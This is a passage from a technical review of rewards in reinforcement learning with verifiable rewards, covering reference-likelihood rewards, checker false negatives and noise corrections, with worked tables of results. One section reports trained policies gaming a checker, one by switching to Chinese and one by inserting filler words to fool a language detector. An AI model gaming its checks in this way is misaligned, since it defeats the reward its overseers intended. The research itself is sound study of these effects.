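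R(y) = Σ π(y|x,zⱼ) × π(y*|x,zⱼ) ÷ Σ π(y|x,zⱼ), summed over the M traces

The algorithm has already sampled a group of responses to each question, so the program reuses their traces. It still has to compute the probability of every answer after every trace. With 16 responses, there are 17 answers (including the reference) and 16 traces, which requires 17 × 16 = 272 short calculations per question, or fewer if some answers are identical.

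The next example has three sampled traces and, for simplicity, only three possible answers. The reference is "No", and the probabilities are hypothetical.

| | "No" | "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trace 1 (sound, in full sentences) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After trace 2 (sound, in a mixed style) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After trace 3 (unsound) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
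| CER for writing this answer | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.150 |

For the full sentence, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. The reward is

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 1.2 = 0.225

VeriFree would give traces 1 and 3 the same reward of 0.1, although trace 1 is sound and trace 3 isn't. If each trace ends in its most probable answer, CER correctly gives the response with trace 1 a higher reward (0.225) than the one with trace 3 (0.150).

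The method works here because trace 2 can end in either correct wording, which connects the sentence with "No". Without such a trace, the method fails. Suppose trace 2 were terse and gave "No" 0.8, the sentence 0.1 and "Yes" 0.1. The correct sentence and the wrong "Yes" would then both earn 0.17.

The response's own trace is always in the sample and usually has a large weight. If no other trace in the group makes the same answer likely, the reward is close to the probability of the reference answer after that one trace, which is VeriFree's reward. CER therefore helps common rewordings much more than rare ones.

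The reward also depends only on the answer, so two responses that end in "No" get the same reward, however good their reasoning is. This is also true of exact match, but VeriFree can give such traces different rewards.

### The same average as exact match, but a different update

Xiao and colleagues prove that CER, averaged over the policy's answers, equals the expected reward under exact match. Sampling an answer from the policy and then a trace given that answer produces the same distribution of traces as sampling a trace directly. The average of ρ(y) is therefore the average of π(y*|x,z) over directly sampled traces, which is the probability that the policy writes the reference word for word.

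The numbers in the example agree. If the three traces are equally likely, the policy writes "No" with a probability of (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.267. It writes the sentence with a probability of 0.4 and "Yes" with 0.333, so the average CER is

0.267 × 0.475 + 0.4 × 0.225 + 0.333 × 0.150 = 0.267

CER depends on the policy's own probabilities, so its full gradient has two parts. One makes responses with high rewards more probable, and the other changes the rewards themselves. Xiao and colleagues leave out the second part and treat each reward as a fixed number, as training algorithms normally do with rewards from outside the model. The new reward can therefore change more than the amount of noise, even though the two objectives are equal for every policy and have the same full gradient. The remaining update raises the probability of any answer whose reward is above the average.

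| Answer | Exact match minus the average | CER minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | +0.73 | +0.21 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| "Yes" | −0.27 | −0.12 |

Exact match treats the correct sentence and the wrong answer, "Yes", alike, while CER discourages "Yes" about three times as much as the sentence. CER is only a partial correction because it still discourages the sentence, which a comparison by meaning would have encouraged.

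Because the theorem fixes the average reward at the probability of the reference wording, any credit for the sentence reduces the credit for "No", which earns 0.475 instead of 1. Xiao and colleagues also show that only an answer identical to the reference can earn the maximum of 1. CER gives credit to other wordings only if the policy still writes "No" some of the time. If it stopped altogether, every answer would earn zero, including the correct ones.

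### Shared traces instead of shared meaning

In the training example about quantum physics, CER gave a positive reward to all 16 answers, which took ten different forms. Some of these forms differed only by a full stop or a leftover formatting command. Exact match would have credited two of the 16 answers.

However, the rewards fell as the answers became less typical of the group. They were near their lowest for "No, quantum physics is not deterministic; it is probabilistic." and for a long sentence about the "probabilistic nature of its states", which few other traces would have produced. This was a favourable case because the bare "No" was fairly probable after most of the traces. In a group that rarely leads to the reference wording, all these rewards would have been low.

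CER can also credit a wrong answer, because it measures only whether two answers tend to follow the same traces. Xiao and colleagues report a question that asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The reference is 14. The policy produced three different answers, which earned the following rewards:

| Answer | CER |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.752 |
| 13 | 0.313 |
| 94 | 0.00004 |

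They explain the reward for 13 by its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure distance between numbers. The answer 13 must have earned its reward because it was likely after traces that also made 14 likely. The multiples in question run from 63 to 973 in steps of 70, so there are (973 − 63) ÷ 70 + 1 = 14 of them. Forgetting to add one gives 13, and a trace that sets up the calculation correctly could easily end in either answer.

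Xiao and colleagues present such graded rewards as a benefit, because they give partial credit to reasoning that is nearly right. That may well be useful early in training, on hard questions. But you can't tell a near miss from a correct rewording by the size of the reward. In the example with three traces, the wrong answer, 13, earned more than the correct sentence. If the policy wrote 14 only a fifth of the time, the average reward would be about 0.2, so 13 would receive a positive advantage and training would make it more probable.

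In mathematics, a rule checker can correct some of these errors, so Xiao and colleagues also tested the average of CER and a rule checker's reward. With this average, the correct answer, 14, would receive 0.876, and the wrong answer, 13, would receive 0.157.

A later method for agents that work over several turns, *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), groups the policy's answers by meaning. It rewards a turn for making several answers from one group more likely, so the reward depends less on any one wording. But the groups come from the policy's own answers, so a consistently wrong policy would be rewarded for the wrong meaning.

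### Results and running times

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, once on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and once on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on six tests. The last column shows how long it took to train the smaller model on the non-mathematics questions using four Nvidia H100 processors.

| Training reward | General questions, 4 billion | General questions, 8 billion | Mathematics, 4 billion | Mathematics, 8 billion | Hours |
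|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 | |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Rule checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 54.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 58.7 |
| General-Reasoner's judge | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 57.5 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 | 67.4 |
| CER and rule checker | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 | not reported |

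On general questions, CER led the judge by 1.0 and 0.5 points without using a second model. With the smaller policy, most of that lead came from two mathematics competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, which have 40 and 30 problems. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, the two rewards were nearly tied, at 63.8% and 63.7%. With the larger policy, CER led on MMLU-Pro by 69.7% to 67.3%. That gap is larger than the choice of test questions would explain, though it still compares single training runs.

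The mathematics results are better evidence that CER credits equivalent answers. Training with exact match, which rejects other notations, scored 6 to 7 points below training with the rule checker. CER recovered nearly all of that difference without any rules. Part of the improvement must come from giving finer rewards than 0 or 1, which VeriFree also does. But CER beat VeriFree by about 2 points on mathematics and about 4 on general questions, which suggests that crediting other wordings helped too. The two methods also differ in other ways, however. For example, VeriFree trains the policy directly on the reference text.

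Exact match did better on the general questions than expected given its faults, ending only 1.2 points behind the judge with the smaller model and 2.3 points behind with the larger one. If rejecting reworded answers did great harm in training, the gap should have been wider here, where answers are often in words, than in mathematics. The policy may have learned to write short answers in the style of the references. The tests may also have missed some of the damage.

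CER's main cost is computation. With 16 traces per estimate, training took 17% longer than with the judge and 49% longer than with exact match. Using fewer traces saves time:

| Traces per estimate | Average accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 48.0 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 48.2 | 59.3 |
| 16 | 48.7 | 67.4 |

With a single trace, the weight cancels out, and the reward is the probability of the reference after that trace, regardless of what the model answered. Accuracy was then no better than with exact match. A second trace added 1.3 points, more than any later doubling. Four traces were enough to do slightly better than the judge in slightly less time.

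Four of the six tests were in mathematics, graded by Math-Verify, and the other two, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, were multiple-choice. None included free-text questions like the one about quantum physics, where CER's most distinctive benefit should appear.

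## 2026: measuring what rejected correct answers cost in training

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, training with exact match did less harm on general questions than its faults would suggest. Several studies, most from 2026, help explain why. Some count the correct answers that checkers reject, and others deliberately add errors to a checker and observe the effect on the policy.

### Rewriting the reference answer

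To measure false negatives, someone normally has to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting the reference answer using rules that cannot change its value. If the reference is 1/2, then 2/4 and 1/2 followed by a full stop are also correct, so a checker that rejects either one has made a mistake.

Xin used 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from mathematics datasets, and the other 2,000 were artificial, to cover forms that are rare in those datasets, such as sets and intervals. The 43 rewriting rules fell into 14 categories, including fractions, square roots, brackets, and spaces and punctuation. Some rules changed the answer's value to test for false positives. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts, and Xin scored each checker only on the categories it is meant to handle.

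| Checker | Accepted, categories it claims to handle | Accepted, all equivalent rewrites | Share of failures due to spaces and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 87% | 50.3% |
| Strings, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 80% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% | 74.1% |

The third column, calculated from Xin's detailed figures, compares all four on the same 31,266 rewrites. Two settings of the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of these, although some of the disagreement involves forms that the plain setting isn't meant to read. Both settings rejected the answer one half when a full stop or a line break followed it.

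The three-stage checker never marked a correct rewrite wrong, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, including every set and every unreduced fraction. It also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative error of one in 10,000.

These percentages depend on the mix of rewrites, half of which changed only spaces or punctuation, and a policy may seldom produce such variants. In a second study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored almost 200,000 responses that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written to mathematics problems. (GRPO is DeepSeek-AI's group-relative algorithm.) Exact match accepted 24.7% of the responses and the most flexible of four rule checkers accepted 26.3%, so exact match missed about 6% of what the flexible rules accepted. Under exact match, 67.0% of the groups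 had no differences in reward to learn from, compared with 64.8% under the flexible rules. Switching between the two changed the sign of an advantage in only 0.8% of groups. The damage from notation therefore looks modest for short mathematical answers.

The audit provides much less evidence about prose. Arithmetic establishes that 2/4 equals 1/2, but whether "Quantum physics is not deterministic" means "No" depends on the question, so a person or a model has to judge such a rewording, as people did for a sample of DARL's reworded references. The closest the audit came to prose was placing "The answer is" before the answer. Three of the checkers accepted between 28% and 49% of these responses. Xin doesn't count the rejections as errors, since a developer may rely on a separate program to extract the answer. The audit did not cover synonyms or word order, and it involved no training.

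### How much of the signal remains

The earlier comparison of rules with judge models used the recall minus the false-positive rate, on the assumption that a checker's errors are otherwise random. Studies of noisy rewards use the same model and often call this difference J. With ρ+ for the false-positive rate and ρ− for the false-negative rate,

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

With exact match and a correct reference, ρ+ is zero and J equals the wording share. Assuming random errors then means assuming that the wording share is the same after every trace.

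Suppose a checker rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so J is 0.7, and the policy is right half the time. The average reward is 0.35. A correct response has an advantage of 0.65 if the checker accepts it and −0.35 if not, so the average advantage of correct responses is 0.35. With a perfect checker, that average would be 0.50. The signal is therefore 70% as strong, even though training discourages three correct responses in ten.

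Dividing by the standard deviation changes this figure. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the remaining signal is then J multiplied by the standard deviation of the true rewards and divided by that of the observed ones. With 30% false negatives, that works out as follows for large groups:

| Policy's accuracy | Signal remaining |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
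| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 15% |

When nearly every response is correct, most of the variation in reward comes from the checker's mistakes. Random false negatives therefore do the least harm at the start of training and the most near the end.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) argues the opposite, that the division cancels the loss entirely, because multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. But random errors change only some of the rewards in a group. In the paper's experiment, flipping 10% of verdicts lowered accuracy by less than the 20% that J would suggest. That result doesn't settle the question, because a weaker signal need not lower accuracy in proportion.

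### Random errors in training

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the model by flipping verdicts at random. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs, used unit tests as the checker, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the language model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
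|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Training improved the model even when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs. At the same J, false negatives did less harm than false positives, and Rad and colleagues warn developers about false positives in particular. The model's low accuracy may explain part of the difference. For a policy that is right 13% of the time, with groups of eight as in these experiments, the noise model predicts roughly a quarter more signal with false negatives than with false positives. Above 50% accuracy, it predicts more signal with false positives. Random false negatives could therefore harm a strong policy more than these results suggest.

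Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that, as long as J is positive, random errors slow training but don't lower the accuracy it can reach. With J at 0.5, the policy would need about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Their runs were too short to test this, and other results are evidence against it in practice. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), policies with noisy rewards got many more attempts per question, but the gap in accuracy remained.

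Many developers penalize a policy for drifting from the original model, and this safeguard also makes the loss permanent. Training then settles where the reward balances the penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that it settles at a lower accuracy when the reward is weaker. The size of the loss varies widely. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 52.2% to 39.5% on a set of mathematics problems, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 52.8% to 51.0%.

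### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows the error rates, the training algorithm can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do so. Their "backward" correction adjusts the reward so that its average is right again, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same idea:

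corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ+) ÷ J

With 30% false negatives and no false positives, an accepted response earns 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, and a rejected one earns 0. Correct responses then average 1, as they should, but the ones the checker wrongly rejected still earn nothing. The formula only multiplies every reward by 1.43, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate, and dividing by the observed standard deviation would undo it.

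The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ−. It gives an accepted response a weight of ρ− and a rejected one a weight of ρ− − 1, which here are 0.3 and −0.7. The weights for a correct response average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A wrong response gets −0.7 if the checker accepts no wrong answers, or −0.6 on average if it accepts a tenth of them. False positives shrink this average penalty but don't reverse it as long as J is positive. Since total probability is fixed, making wrong responses less probable makes correct ones more probable.

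Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10%. They report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the format of the answer. With the errors that real checkers make, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues tested their correction with a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct solutions and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. A small Llama model's score on school mathematics rose from 52.5% to 59.2%, and a small Qwen model's rose from 70.9% to 73.2%.

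However, a single rate can't correct a bias between styles. If a checker rejects every full sentence and accepts every bare "No", a correct full sentence gets −0.7 each time, so the error never averages out. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found a comparable limit with wrong reference answers. Policies trained on wrong references did 8 to 10% worse than those trained on correct ones, and the improved algorithms tested did no better than the basic one. False negatives had also distorted earlier research on this question. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the answers labeled wrong in one dataset from that research were correct, and had been mislabeled because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

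### Rejections that a policy can learn to avoid

When a checker's errors depend on how a response is worded, the policy can influence them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic and compare them with random ones. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check, and made the checker reject certain correct responses. One rule rejected any response containing the marker that opens a displayed formula, which was the most common formatting habit under normal training. Another rejected any response without that marker. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after 500 training steps.

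| Correct responses rejected | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20%, at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 50%, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| All with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| All without the formula marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that false negatives delay training without changing the final result much. That describes Qwen3 well, but OLMo 3 lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct responses at random, and 8.9 points when it had to use the marker. It lost almost nothing when it had to avoid the marker, because the rejections ended once it stopped writing the marker. A policy can't escape random rejections this way. False positives did far more damage. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" brought both models down to 2% or less.

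In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct response in English, which at first meant almost every correct response. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo 3 learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. In both cases the false-negative rate fell quickly and accuracy then rose, though later than it would have otherwise.

The same should happen with style features that references share across a dataset, such as giving a bare phrase instead of a sentence. Rejections over wording peculiar to one reference probably act more like random noise and last longer, which fits the persistent false negatives in TinyV's training runs. This is an inference, since Egashira and colleagues tested only arithmetic with artificial rules.

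Style can also be linked to reasoning quality, and then a positive J does not guarantee that training will improve accuracy. In the first section's example, full-sentence traces were correct 90% of the time and matched the reference 9% of the time, while clipped traces were correct 30% of the time and matched it 15% of the time. If the policy writes each kind half the time, it is correct 60% of the time and exact match accepts 12%, so the false-negative rate is 80% and J is 0.2. The noise model predicts slow improvement. But clipped traces receive more reward, and if the policy switched to them entirely, its accuracy would fall to 30% while its exact-match score rose to 15%. The policy could instead keep its careful reasoning and learn to end with "No". Which change comes first depends on which is easier to learn, and that can't be determined from the overall error rates.

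### Rejections that come in clusters

Averaging over a group should reduce the effect of a checker's mistakes if they are independent. In the second of the two studies, Xin tested for independence in 24,998 groups of eight responses. The correlation of errors within a group was 0.53, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the checker is wrong about all of a group or none of it. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the eight verdicts carry as much information as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Sampling 16 responses would raise this only to 1.8.

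The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.09 for stray spaces, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Formatting slips probably vary from one attempt to the next, while the question determines whether the answer contains a square root. If so, rejections of prose answers should also cluster by question, because all attempts at a question are compared with the same reference wording.

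Part of the 0.53 correlation may come from differences in question difficulty rather than the form of the answer. Hard questions can produce many errors in a group and easy ones few, which creates a correlation even if the errors on each question are independent. Xin did not separate the two causes, and computed the errors from the rule checkers' verdicts, not human labels.

False negatives do a different kind of damage when they cluster on particular questions. If a checker had a 30% false-negative rate and all its errors fell on the same questions, the policy would learn at full strength from 70% of the questions. It would learn nothing from the rest, the ones whose references are hardest to match, because every response to them would earn zero. No correct response would score lower than another correct response to the same question.

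### What adapting to the reference costs

As a policy adopts the accepted style, it loses less reward because of wording, but it may also lose variety. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts some loss of variety even with a perfect checker, because the correct way of answering that is most probable at the start gains probability from the others and eventually replaces them. If the policy began with "Quantum physics is not deterministic." at 0.6 and "No" at 0.3, a checker that accepted both would tend to leave only the sentence, while exact match would leave only "No". By this account, strict matching mainly affects which wording survives. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction on different wordings of one answer.

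Egashira and colleagues' data contain a slight sign that the solutions themselves became less varied. When they counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, Qwen3 solved 91.0% after normal training and 88.8% after learning to avoid the formula marker, while OLMo 3 solved 96.2% and 95.2%. The data show more clearly that changing style takes training, since accuracy in the test with English couldn't start to rise until the policy had learned to get around the rule.

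All these experiments used checkers that accept or reject an answer. A reference-likelihood reward is continuous, so even a trace that makes the reference improbable receives a small reward. A policy might therefore adopt the reference's style sooner under such a reward than under a checker that initially rejects almost every answer. VeriFree would strengthen this effect because it trains the policy directly on the reference text. Confirming this would require tracking the wording share of a policy's correct answers during training, which DARL's averages over reworded references don't show.
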